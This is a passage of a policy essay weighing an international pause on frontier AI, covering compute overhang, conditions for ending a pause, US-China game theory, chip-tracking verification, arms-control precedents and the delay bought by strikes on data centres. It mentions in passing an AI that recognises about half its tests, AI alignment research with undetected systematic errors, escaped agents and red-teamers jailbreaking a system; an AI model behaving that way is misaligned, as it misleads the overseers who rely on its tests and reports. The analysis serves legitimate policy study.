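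Much of this supports the case for a pause. Half an hour on that chip is roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a ten-thousandth of the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval, so researchers could run thousands of such experiments during a halt. But the Sanders and Casar bill would almost certainly rule out the experiment on Opus 4.8, because it would ban modifying large systems. A sensible pause would exempt such experiments.

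Belrose's side can reply that if the world had stopped at GPT-4, there would have been no Opus 4.8 to run the agents. That is a good argument against having paused in 2023 but a weaker one against pausing now, because it doesn't follow that researchers also need the next generation.

The agents in the study could repair only faults that somebody already knew how to measure, and nobody checked whether the repairs would survive extensive further training. Agents would get far less feedback on a fault that is rare or appears only after days of independent work. Chen and colleagues fear that alignment will therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, a model that speeds up both kinds of research could widen the gap.

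*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and co-authors, 2026) argues that even AI systems that never sabotage their alignment research could produce convincing results with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems spot. Developers who wrongly believe they have solved alignment will go ahead, when they could wait if they knew it was unsolved.

There is less evidence about what companies do with a real pause. Anthropic says it spent part of its November delay on security repairs. OpenAI's August pause did not prevent a breach by another agent in September. A few weeks seem enough for useful security repairs, but no company has yet shown that a pause led to better alignment.

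### The overhang

Belrose also feared what would happen when a pause ended. If researchers kept improving their methods and factories kept making chips during the pause, developers could then use all the accumulated gains at once. This build-up is called an overhang.

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and the world's stock of AI chips doubles every ten months. Governments cap the size of training runs for two years but leave research and chip production alone. By the end,

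better methods: 3² = 9

more chips: 2^(24/10) ≈ 5.3

combined: 9 × 5.3 ≈ 48

Developers could then train a model with about 48 times the effective compute (raw computing power multiplied by efficiency) of the last model before the cap.

The pause wouldn't put AI ahead of where it would have been, because effective compute would have risen 48-fold over those two years anyway if training runs had grown in line with the chip stock. But after a pause, the increase could come within months, leaving much less time to study the models in between.

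*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that a limit on training compute doesn't pause AI development, because better data and methods keep improving the models below the limit. Companies would use the ninefold gain from methods during the two years, and only the 5.3-fold gain from chips would arrive suddenly at the end. If governments instead banned new frontier models but allowed small experiments, developers could release the combined 48-fold gain when the ban ended.

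The total gain in effective compute over the last model before the pause depends heavily on how long the pause lasts and what else governments restrict. Under a cap on training size, developers would already have used the part that comes from better methods by the time governments lifted the cap:

| What governments restrict | After six months | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
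| Training size only | 2.6-fold | 48-fold | About 15,600-fold |
| Training size, with the chip stock frozen | 1.7-fold | 9-fold | 243-fold |
| Training size, with research on methods stopped | 1.5-fold | 5.3-fold | 64-fold |
| Training size, with research and chip growth at half speed | 1.6-fold | 6.9-fold | About 125-fold |
| All of them, completely | None | None | None |

The five-year figures assume that both trends continue, which is doubtful. Researchers who can't run large experiments would probably find fewer improvements, and investors may buy fewer chips if nobody can train a larger model on them. But companies would still need chips to run the models they already sell.

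Belrose thought governments would find hardware much harder to restrict than training, because chips have so many other uses. The pause Holden Karnofsky preferred in *We’re Not Ready* (2023) covers both building more AI hardware and researching better algorithms. MIRI's draft restricts that research but lets member countries buy more chips, so it would leave part of the overhang in place. Sanders's separate bill against new data centres would slow growth in the number of chips in the United States.

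Governments could also lift the limits in steps. After a two-year ban on new frontier models, catching up over two years would require effective compute to grow at twice its usual rate, measured in doublings per year. Catching up over four years would require one and a half times the usual rate, which is far better than lifting all the limits at once.

A made-up example shows how the overhang and slower research combine. Suppose dangerous AI is two years away and safety researchers make three points of progress a year, so they would have six points when it arrived. During a two-year pause they work at half speed, because they have no new models to study, and gain three points. If the two years after the pause go as they would have without it, the total is nine. If the overhang shortens those two years to one, the total is six and the pause has made no difference. If it shortens them to four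 months, the total is four and the pause has made things worse. Slower research therefore can't make a pause harmful without a sudden restart, which governments can do something about.

### Pause now or later?

Sanders's appeal of 3 September, *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026), quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the Hugging Face agents. Patel did not like being associated with the appeal. He wrote that "pausing right now would increase the risk of AI takeover", according to Tech Times UK's *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). He accepted that a pause could become necessary later, but he wanted its supporters to explain what it was for.

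Patel would support a pause to make sure that the AI systems about to start an intelligence explosion were "well monitored, robustly aligned, and capable enough to align their successors". He also warned that computing infrastructure would keep accumulating during a halt. On his view, a pause is most useful just before AI takes over AI research, when developers have the systems they need to check. The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 is a small, early test of whether AI systems can align their successors.

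His question is a good one for Sanders, whose bill would end the pause once a department had staff and rules. Christiano has an answer. On Patel's own podcast in November, he said that the frontier companies' security was too weak for a later slowdown to go smoothly. If a company built a very powerful system and held it back, somebody might steal the system or the methods behind it. He also doubted that companies would notice problems in time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sums up Christiano's advice as pausing progress in frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready. Such a pause would also prevent the ninefold gain from better methods in the two-year example.

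The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can stop at the right moment. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down. A plan to pause just before superintelligence works only if someone recognises the moment and people have time to act. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, argues in *AI pause the case for ASAP* that the world can't stop instantly and would move further into danger while it slowed down.

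Some people fear that governments can pause only once, or that the public will turn against AI safety if governments pause and no disaster follows. Grace thinks a first pause would make a second much more likely. OpenAI's second pause, a month after its first, weakly supports her view, though a company can change its mind more easily than a group of governments.

Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, considers another reason to wait before pausing, that human-level AI could help with safety research. He expects a pause to be harder to arrange then than now. He is probably right, since a system that could do most jobs would be worth far more to its owner than today's models, and a government would also lose more by giving it up.

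The case for starting early is stronger for security, inspections and agreements than for a full halt, because all three take time and Patel's later pause would need them too.

### How a pause could end

A pause also needs a way to end. In a July 2026 paper, Finke looked at nuclear, naval, biological and environmental treaties and found that none set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. Most specify only how a country can leave. For AI, he considers several conditions for raising or removing a cap on training compute. He judges each by how well it tracks the danger, how easily the parties could verify it, how much freedom it leaves them and whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

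| Condition for resuming | Tracks the danger | Easy to verify | How it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Developers spend the wait preparing for a rush |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Someone causes an incident to keep the pause going |
| Countries create one global AI project | Medium | High | A country whose membership is essential can block the restart |
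| Safety research and society's preparations advance far enough | High | Medium | Nobody agrees on how far is enough |
| None; the limits stay unless all parties agree to end them | Medium | High | The limits outlast the danger |

The grades are Finke's own judgement, and the one for incidents looks generous. He acknowledges that it may be unclear whether AI or its user caused an incident. A period without incidents also shows only that models below the cap are safe, whereas the decision is about models above it.

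Safety progress is the condition closest to what people want to know, so it matters whether anyone can turn it into a test. An expert council could vote on whether the risk was low enough, but a government might weigh the risks differently and ignore the result. Finke also considers two other tests. One is a mathematical proof that a model won't do certain things, which many developers regard as out of reach. The other is a complete account of the concepts inside a model that explain its output, but researchers haven't agreed on what would count as success.

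Attack tests are more practical. Developers can pay testers to try to make a system produce harmful output, and resume development only if the testers fail. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the system to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A pause conditioned on the first result would have ended too soon.

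Finke recommends that countries agree on limits first and on the conditions for relaxing them later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions. These would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would then have to accept the proposal. If they couldn't, they could agree to extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. Countries took a similar approach to the ozone layer, committing themselves to research in 1985 before they agreed on cuts, but Finke would have the limits on AI apply from the start.

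His plan would also let a country withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose that length because it is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. But a member that already had the chips could plan its training run during the notice period and start on the day it left.

If researchers never meet the conditions, the limits would stay under MIRI's draft or the Statement on Superintelligence, and everyone would go on losing the benefits of stronger AI. Under Finke's plan, a lack of agreement could end the limits after five years even though the danger was as great as before. If the limits covered only the size of training runs, the stock of chips would by then have grown to 64 times its original size. Finke would prefer to raise the cap gradually, but countries that couldn't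 agree on conditions might not agree on a schedule either.

*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* proposes a slowdown that would last until developers built superintelligence, so nobody would have to decide when to end it. But the slowdown would then end with a superintelligence whether or not anyone had learned to control it.

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky suggests that developers should resume only as far as the risk of catastrophe stays negligible, then pause again. They would need to show that the next step was safe, which is much easier than showing that superintelligence is safe. But each step would require a convincing test, and Astra could already recognise about half of the tests it took.

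## Would rivals stop too, and could cheating be detected?

A pause with good tests and a sensible plan for ending it would still fail if a capable rival ignored it. For the United States, that rival is China, and Trump refuses to slow AI development largely because he thinks China would use the time to overtake. How much China could gain depends first on the size of the American lead.

### How far China trails

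Finke, citing Emberson's 2026 estimate, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. That fits Amodei's range of six to 12 months and the roughly six months that Scher and colleagues think a lone American pause would gain. None of these figures can fully reflect unreleased models.

The United States could therefore pause alone for about half a year before losing its lead over China. If every American frontier company had copied Anthropic's six-week delay, the country would have lost about a fifth of a seven-month lead. The Sanders and Casar bill would probably use up the whole lead before its new department was running. After a two-year pause, China would be 17 months ahead if it kept up its present speed.

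China might not keep its current pace once it caught up with the United States. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite research suggesting that catching up with the frontier is easier than pushing it forward. A company that is behind can train its model on a leading model's answers, a technique called distillation. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies would soon have no better models to copy. Six months is a reasonable estimate of how long China needs to catch up, but it is little help in predicting how fast China would pull ahead afterwards.

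Theft could also erase the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which experts generally place AI companies at level two or three. Only level five would keep out a well-resourced state that made the theft a top priority.

America's lead in chips looks more durable. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks China is close enough in AI to believe it can catch up, VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports. A country that expects to win gives up more by stopping, so that belief matters in a negotiation.

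### A race between two countries

A simple game shows how the decision depends on the danger. The United States and China each choose to halt or to race. If both halt, each gets 6. If anyone races, there is a chance p of a catastrophe that gives both of them −100. Otherwise the winner gets 10 and the loser 0. A country that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. The average payoffs are:

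| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States halts** | 6 each | United States: −100p; China: 10 − 110p |
| **United States races** | United States: 10 − 110p; China: −100p | 5 − 105p each |

Against a country that halts, racing pays only if

10 − 110p > 6, so p < 4/110, or about 3.6%

Below that level, the two countries are in the same prisoner's dilemma as the AI companies. Each races whatever the other does, and both get less than the 6 they would have got by halting together. Above that level, neither country wants to race if its rival halts. But if the rival races, a country gets 5 − 105p by racing too and −100p by halting, so racing is better for any p below 100%. In this game, halting alone makes a country no safer and gives up its chance of winning.

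So above 3.6% both countries prefer a joint halt, but each still races if it expects the other to race. Hassabis and Amodei take roughly this position when they say they would slow down if others did.

How sure a country has to be about its rival depends on p. If q is the chance that the rival will halt, halting is the better choice when

q > 5(1 − p) ÷ (1 + 105p)

When p is below 3.6%, no amount of trust is enough, and inspectors have to deter cheating. Suppose a country caught cheating loses its head start because the other resumes work and the two race on even terms. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught exceeds (4 − 110p) ÷ 5(1 − p).

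| Chance of catastrophe if anyone races | Confidence needed that the rival will halt | Chance of detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | No level is enough | 80% |
| 1% | No level is enough | 59% |
| 2% | No level is enough | 37% |
| 5% | 76% | None |
| 10% | 39% | None |
| 20% | 18% | None |

Fairly weak inspections can be enough for governments that fear AI, because they mainly need reassurance. Governments that don't fear it need inspections good enough to catch most cheats, but they are also the least likely to accept inspectors.

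At the medians from the AI Impacts surveys, 5% and then 10%, both countries would be in the lower half of the table. A president who calls the danger a hoax would be in the top row. A strong lead makes agreement even harder. If the United States thought it had an 80% chance of winning an open race, it would prefer that race to a joint halt whenever p was below about 1.9%.

The payoffs are invented, and the threshold depends on them. If winning were worth 20, racing against a country that halts would be the better choice up to a catastrophe risk of about 11.7%. If catastrophe instead counted as −1,000, the limit would be about 0.4%. People who agree about the risk can still disagree about racing because they value victory differently.

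The game also treats p as the same whether one country races or two, which is probably its worst simplification. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing itself raises the risk. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have each generation of AI for half as long before the next arrives, so they get less safety work out of it. If one racer creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and a second would raise it above about 14.3%, a country does better to halt even while its rival races.

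Their own game begins as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 4 for racing alone, 3 for a joint halt, 2 for a joint race and 0 for halting alone. After setting out the dangers, they cut the value of a joint race to 1. That makes a joint race worse for both countries, but racing is still each country's best move because it gets 4 rather than 3 if the other halts, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races.

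They therefore need further arguments. One is that winning the race may be worth less than it seems, since an AI only slightly better than a rival's might not let its owner dominate anyone. If that lowered the value of racing alone below 3, their game would have the same structure as the one above when p is over 3.6%. They also argue that a country's choice affects what its rival does. On their second set of numbers, halting is the better choice if it lowers the chance that the rival races by more than 33 percentage points. They warn against relying on the exact values, but the point about influence is a good one, and the simple game ignores it by having each side choose without knowing the other's choice.

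They also count four kinds of catastrophe besides misaligned AI. People who control an obedient AI could misuse it, a frightened rival could start a war, a series of disruptions could bring down society, or people could gradually hand over power to machines. Technical alignment would not by itself prevent any of these. If each of the five had an independent 1% chance, the chance of at least one would be about 4.9%, which is over the threshold even for a government that thinks its engineers will probably keep control.

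Besides halting or racing, real governments can slow down a little, watch how rivals respond and adjust, which makes cooperation easier than in a game with a single move. But they also have to worry about third countries, and about companies that want different things from their governments. Under MAIM, a country has less need to believe a rival's promises because it can sabotage the rival's project.

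### What inspectors would count

Each side would begin verifying the other's compliance by tracking chips. Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police locate existing chips by comparing sales records with owners' declarations, electricity use and tips from insiders. New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them, and inspectors could follow each batch from the factory.

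Inspectors would have to account for nearly every chip. If a country had a million H100-class chips and inspectors could account for 95% of them, 50,000 would be missing. At the useful rate given earlier, those chips could finish a training run at the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. They would also draw tens of megawatts, so inspectors could check the count against electricity use.

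American export policy may be making this harder. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy from Nvidia because it is trying to develop its own. Limits on sales help preserve the American lead, but they also give China a reason to build a separate supply chain. The plan to track new chips relies on there being only one supply chain.

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether the chips are training a new model, which would break the rules, or only running an existing one. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to report which is happening, but nobody has yet developed devices they would trust for this. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the machines, which would put commercial and military secrets at risk.

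*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed an earlier and looser design. Countries would report the size and location of their large chip clusters and regularly test their ability to stop a dangerous training run. They would also promise to negotiate a procedure for outside investigations and an agency to oversee the treaty. This leaves the hardest part for later, since a country could join before agreeing to admit investigators.

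Miotti's draft would also forbid countries to possess models above the limit, including existing ones. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but they can't prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model. MIRI's version lets people keep existing models, so inspectors would have less to verify.

Research is harder to detect than hardware, so verification depends on people reporting violations. Under Miotti's draft, someone who knew of an illegal project could report it either to the country where it was happening or to a trusted international agency, and countries would have to protect such whistleblowers. If the government itself ran the project, only reporting to the agency would help. Automation could also weaken this check, because a secret project that left most of the work to AI would have far fewer researchers who might report it.

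Finke mentions a more ambitious arrangement in which countries hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop it by withholding a key, but he doesn't rely on it. He assumes great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations, which is a weak restraint on a government that expects a decisive advantage.

### Why a fixed limit wears out

Suppose inspectors solved all these problems and no training run anywhere exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP. Models would still improve as algorithmic efficiency rose. At the common estimate of a threefold gain each year, the gain over three years is

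3³ = 27

A run at the limit would then achieve what takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. To hold capability steady, governments would have to lower the cap by the same factor:

| After | Gain if efficiency doubles yearly | Gain if it triples | Gain if it rises fivefold | Cap needed if it triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 2-fold | 3-fold | 5-fold | 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Two years | 4-fold | 9-fold | 25-fold | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
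| Three years | 8-fold | 27-fold | 125-fold | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Five years | 32-fold | 243-fold | 3,125-fold | 4.1 × 10²¹ FLOP |

In a little over four years, the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft now requires only monitoring and approval. Inspectors would then have to oversee many more laboratories, most of which have no interest in superintelligence.

Miotti expected this and wanted the parties to review the cap at least once a year. Even with annual reviews, a cap that was right at one meeting would be three times too loose by the next. Negotiators could allow for that by setting the cap at a third of the level they thought safe, but they would have to agree on a new cut every year, and a country that regretted the treaty could object each time.

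The alternative is to slow the gains by restricting research, as MIRI would. This keeps the cap useful for longer, but it means policing ideas rather than counting machines. A treaty that lasts a few years could probably rely on lower caps, but one that lasts for decades would also need the research limits, which are the hardest part for inspectors to check.

### Missiles, nerve gas and anthrax

The best precedent for counting hardware is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side sent inspectors to the other's bases to count missiles and watch their destruction. Inspectors also lived outside one missile factory in each country, where they could check any departing vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile. They couldn't go inside the factory,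 but they didn't need to, because every finished missile had to leave through the gate.

The treaty worked for decades. Its inspections ended in 2001, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned cruise missile.

The clearest failure is the 1972 convention on biological weapons, which banned them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous weapons programme, partly inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. American intelligence could photograph the buildings but couldn't tell what went on in them. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, the Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

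The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They saw large fermenters and a chamber for explosive tests, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive, and the visitors could not tell what the fermenters had been used for. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had been offensive.

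Chemical weapons fall between the two. Inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. But investigators concluded that Syria's air force kept using chlorine and sarin after the country joined the treaty in 2013. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, yet no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. This is discouraging for MIRI's draft, which relies on a similar power, because a right to inspect is of little use if governments find it too provocative to exercise.

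Verifying an AI treaty would resemble verifying both the missile treaty and the biological one. Frontier training needs large, expensive hardware that inspectors can count, which makes it considerably easier to monitor than germs. But the missile treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so a single missile proved a violation, while a chip, like a fermenter, can be used for permitted or banned work. Inspectors would therefore need to go inside AI facilities, whereas the missile inspectors could mostly stay at the gate. Insiders can also reveal what satellites miss, as Pasechnik did when he defected, though that was 17 years after the biological convention opened for signature.

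Fear helped governments accept nuclear inspections, but few leaders now speak of AI with similar fear. Finke notes that John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and that nuclear inspectors later received more control than any earlier voluntary agreement had given an international body.

### Where the talks stand

Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September 2026, and the two governments agreed to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, in which the White House calls the arrangement the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue and China calls it the China-US AI Dialogue. Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the American name doesn't imply a focus on superintelligence.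 According to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the talks are for exchanging views on risks and benefits.

Nobody has agreed to any limits, and even the incident channel needs a good deal of work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that accesses websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

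A channel like this verifies nothing, since each government decides what to report. It could still help, because domestic reporting rules would give both governments better information about their own companies, and a warning could stop one side from mistaking an escaped agent for an attack. But McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the present relationship allows.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should start without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the meeting mentions this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), citing Xinhua, quotes Xi as saying the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". Either government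 could break an unwritten promise about its own military decisions without the other finding out, so the agreement avoids the problem of verification.

The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi were going to do "joint guardrails" on AI, and said the trouble with superintelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. Still, this was a notable change, since he had spent the autumn rejecting limits.

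The US and China kept competing throughout. On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Before the summit he had also said that the two countries would share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be a useful start, because two governments that measure danger in the same way are more likely to agree.

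Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of the dialogue in September. They scheduled the next for 27 November, and officials were preparing it through the two countries' existing trade talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Using the trade talks gives the dialogue senior leaders and regular meetings, but a quarrel over tariffs could then hold up work on AI safety.

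The United Nations has moved more slowly and has less power. In 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, backed the idea of an AI agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear sites. In August 2025 the General Assembly instead created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military AI. Neither can inspect a data centre or order anyone to stop. Miotti would have countries report suspected dangerous projects to the Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

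## How much delay would strikes on data centres buy?

A government that lost hope of an agreement could try to stop a rival by bombing its data centres. MIRI's draft treaty and MAIM both keep that threat in reserve, but it is of little use unless an attack would delay the rival long enough to matter. In one quantitative model, the delay is very roughly one to five years, and at most three if the attack comes late.

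### Why lost chips matter less than they seem to

Bombs can destroy only chips that exist, and the industry is growing so fast that most of the chips it will own in two years have yet to be made. Suppose, as in the overhang example, that a country's stock of AI chips doubles every ten months. An attack destroys 90% of them, but the country goes on adding new ones exactly as it had planned. If the old stock counts as 1, the stock t months after the attack is

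2^(t/10) − 0.9

The country regains its old stock of chips when 2^(t/10) reaches 1.9, which takes about nine months. Without the attack, it would have had four times its old stock after 20 months. After losing nine-tenths of its chips, it reaches that level in about 23 months, only three months later.

More generally, if the attack destroys a share L of the chips and the country needs M times its old stock for some future model, the delay in months is

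10 × log₂(1 + L/M)

| Share destroyed | Time to regain the old level | Delay in reaching twice that level | Four times | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.8 months | 3.2 months | 1.7 months | 0.7 months |
| 90% | 9.3 months | 5.4 months | 2.9 months | 1.2 months |
| 100% | 10 months | 5.8 months | 3.2 months | 1.4 months |

A country that lost every chip would need only ten months to replace them, because it had already planned to add that many in that time. Better training methods would also speed recovery. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling each year, a country that had lost 90% of its chips would regain its old effective compute in a little under six months. This estimate is optimistic, since researchers need chips to find better methods.

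The results depend heavily on the country building as planned. Reaching four times the old stock would take 11 months longer than planned if the country added chips at half the planned rate, and about 15 months longer if it added none for a year and then resumed its programme. The delay is longest if new chips depend on the old ones, for example because customers' payments for using the old chips fund the next purchase. The country's stock would then have to grow again from a tenth of its former size, which would take 33 months.

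Growth may also slow without an attack. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold rise in the compute stock adds a year to the time companies need to expand further. If the next tenfold rise took 45 months instead of 33, the average doubling time would be nearly 14 months, and the three-month delay would grow to four months. But Epoch AI points out that companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by moving chips from other work. They could do the same after an attack.

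### A model of attacks on compute

The quantitative model starts with the effective compute that a country would need for an AI that outperforms human AI researchers, or for superintelligence. It takes the growth of the world's chip stock from Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which bases its figures on bottlenecks in chip supply. It then divides that stock between the United States and China. China's share of the world's AI compute falls from about 14% at the start to 9% by the time of the attack, assuming the United States closes off some of China's imports, smuggling and remote rentals.

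Another part of the model, from the AI Futures Project, estimates how quickly researchers with a given amount of compute find better methods. The modeller removes some of the compute, runs the forecast again and compares when the country reaches each milestone. The scenarios differ in what the attacker destroys and whether it attacks more than once.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Effect on the timeline |
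|---|---|---|
| Minimal, existing chips | Destroys 50–90% of a country's compute once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, future chips | Disrupts the supply of new chips | A peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Does both | A similar peak, but later attacks still cause a substantial delay |
| Maximal | Does both, then keeps destroying 90% of the new compute each month | The longest delay |

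Disrupting the supply of compute has a large effect early on, when most of what a superintelligence would need has yet to be built. By the time powerful models exist, most of the necessary chips are already running. A government would therefore gain the most delay by attacking before it had much evidence of the danger, which is also when an attack would be hardest to justify to its allies or voters.

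An attack during the last year of development did not delay superintelligence by more than three years in any of the scenarios. The simple calculation gives a similar figure for the maximal scenario. A country that loses 90% of its chips and then 90% of every new batch always has a tenth of the chips it planned to have, which puts it 33 months behind. The two figures are close partly by chance, because the calculation ignores training methods.

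A rule of thumb in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* suggests a shorter delay. It treats a lasting tenfold advantage in compute, which it says America has over China, as worth about one to two years. The delay might be longer for a leading country that lost its chips, because it would have nobody to learn from, as China can from America.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same broad conclusion without a numerical model. They find it implausible that deterrence could halt AI permanently, because some progress doesn't depend on large clusters of chips in particular places. They also expect AI to improve surveillance, which could make covert sabotage harder over time. If so, a state that relied on sabotage would lose its less dangerous options first and then have to choose between attacking openly and giving up.

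### How the attacked country could respond

The government could take over the surviving chips and give them to its leading AI project. The model assumes that the project gets nine-tenths of these chips and of all later ones, and uses them only for research and training. This nearly cancels the delay from the medium scenario. If the attacker has only disrupted the supply of new chips, the leading project can end up with more compute than it would have had in peacetime.

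Suppose the leading company owns a fifth of the country's AI chips. The model assumes that serving customers takes 37% of such a company's compute, so its researchers have the other 63%, or 12.6% of the national stock. An attack then destroys half of all the chips in the country, and the government gives the company nine-tenths of the rest. Its researchers now have 45% of the original national stock, more than three times what they had before. The attack would have to destroy more than 86% of the country's chips to leave them with less compute than before.

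The example is too favourable to the government, since seizing the chips would take time, and chips scattered across many sites are less useful for one large training run than the same number in one place. Businesses that relied on them for other work would also suffer. But a country at war would probably accept that harm, and a half-successful attack could do more to concentrate AI development than to slow it.

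The modeller admits that private investors would probably stop paying for data centres that a foreign air force might destroy, but assumes that the government would make up the difference and keep construction on schedule. That is plausible for a rich country that has just been attacked and believes AI will decide the outcome. It is much less plausible if the attack also wrecks the economy or starts a long war. In those cases the model understates the delay, because it counts only lost compute.

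The model also assumes that AI greatly speeds up AI research, which shortens the delay because better methods soon make up for missing chips. If LeCun is right and progress stays gradual, an attack might delay the victim for longer, but there would be much less reason to launch one.

Any attack large enough to gain years would also be very difficult. The modeller expects it to involve several dozen targets and considers a Chinese attack on the United States almost infeasible. The United States has far more compute to destroy, and China has less ability to project force overseas. China also relies on imported chips, so disrupting supply would hurt Chinese companies. A proportionate American counterattack could leave China further behind than before.

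Delaney gives a 60% probability to a Chinese attack that delays American AI projects by at least six months. If bombing is close to impossible for China, nearly all of that 60% has to come from cyberattacks and other covert sabotage. The model doesn't cover those, and the modeller says nobody knows how much delay they would cause.

A delay of only a year or two might not deter a government that hoped to dominate the world afterwards. And if the attacker wanted the extra time for safety research, its victim would probably move its AI development into secret military facilities.

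### The drone strikes on Amazon

On 1 March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports that drones directly hit two in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near the third, in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, power cuts and water damage from firefighting.

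The disruption at first seemed local and limited. Amazon groups its data centres into zones, and puts at least three zones in each region so that the others can take over if one fails. Mike Chapple, who teaches information technology at the University of Notre Dame, told AP that losing one data centre should hardly matter to Amazon, but that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the work.

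The damage was much worse than it first appeared. In April Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region became unavailable. At the end of that month, the company listed 37 disrupted services in the Emirates and expected repairs to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

In mid-September Amazon announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that Amazon had tried every option for recovering data that customers had not moved in time. Amazon was still working on the other two Emirati zones and promised another update on Bahrain in early 2027.

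Amazon's customers recovered far better than its data centres did. The company began advising them in March to move elsewhere, and most of those in Bahrain did so before the region failed. Amazon says most customers have since restarted elsewhere from backups or copied data (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*).

The loss had little effect on Amazon as a whole. The company has 39 regions with at least three zones each, so if all zones were the same size, Bahrain and the lost Emirati zone would make up about 3% of the total. Amazon has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, mostly for new infrastructure.

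This fits the model in one respect, since a growing company can absorb the permanent loss of a few sites. But Iran damaged a tiny share of a worldwide network, whereas the model's attackers destroy at least half of one country's compute. Amazon's customers could move to other regions because those regions had room for them. A loss on the model's scale would leave far less spare capacity, and Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with Amazon, told Haranas that capacity was already scarce.

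Moving a training run is also harder than moving a bank's website. The run needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them, and few data centres have that many free. A company that had saved a recent copy of its partly trained model elsewhere could resume training from that copy, but only once it found enough chips.

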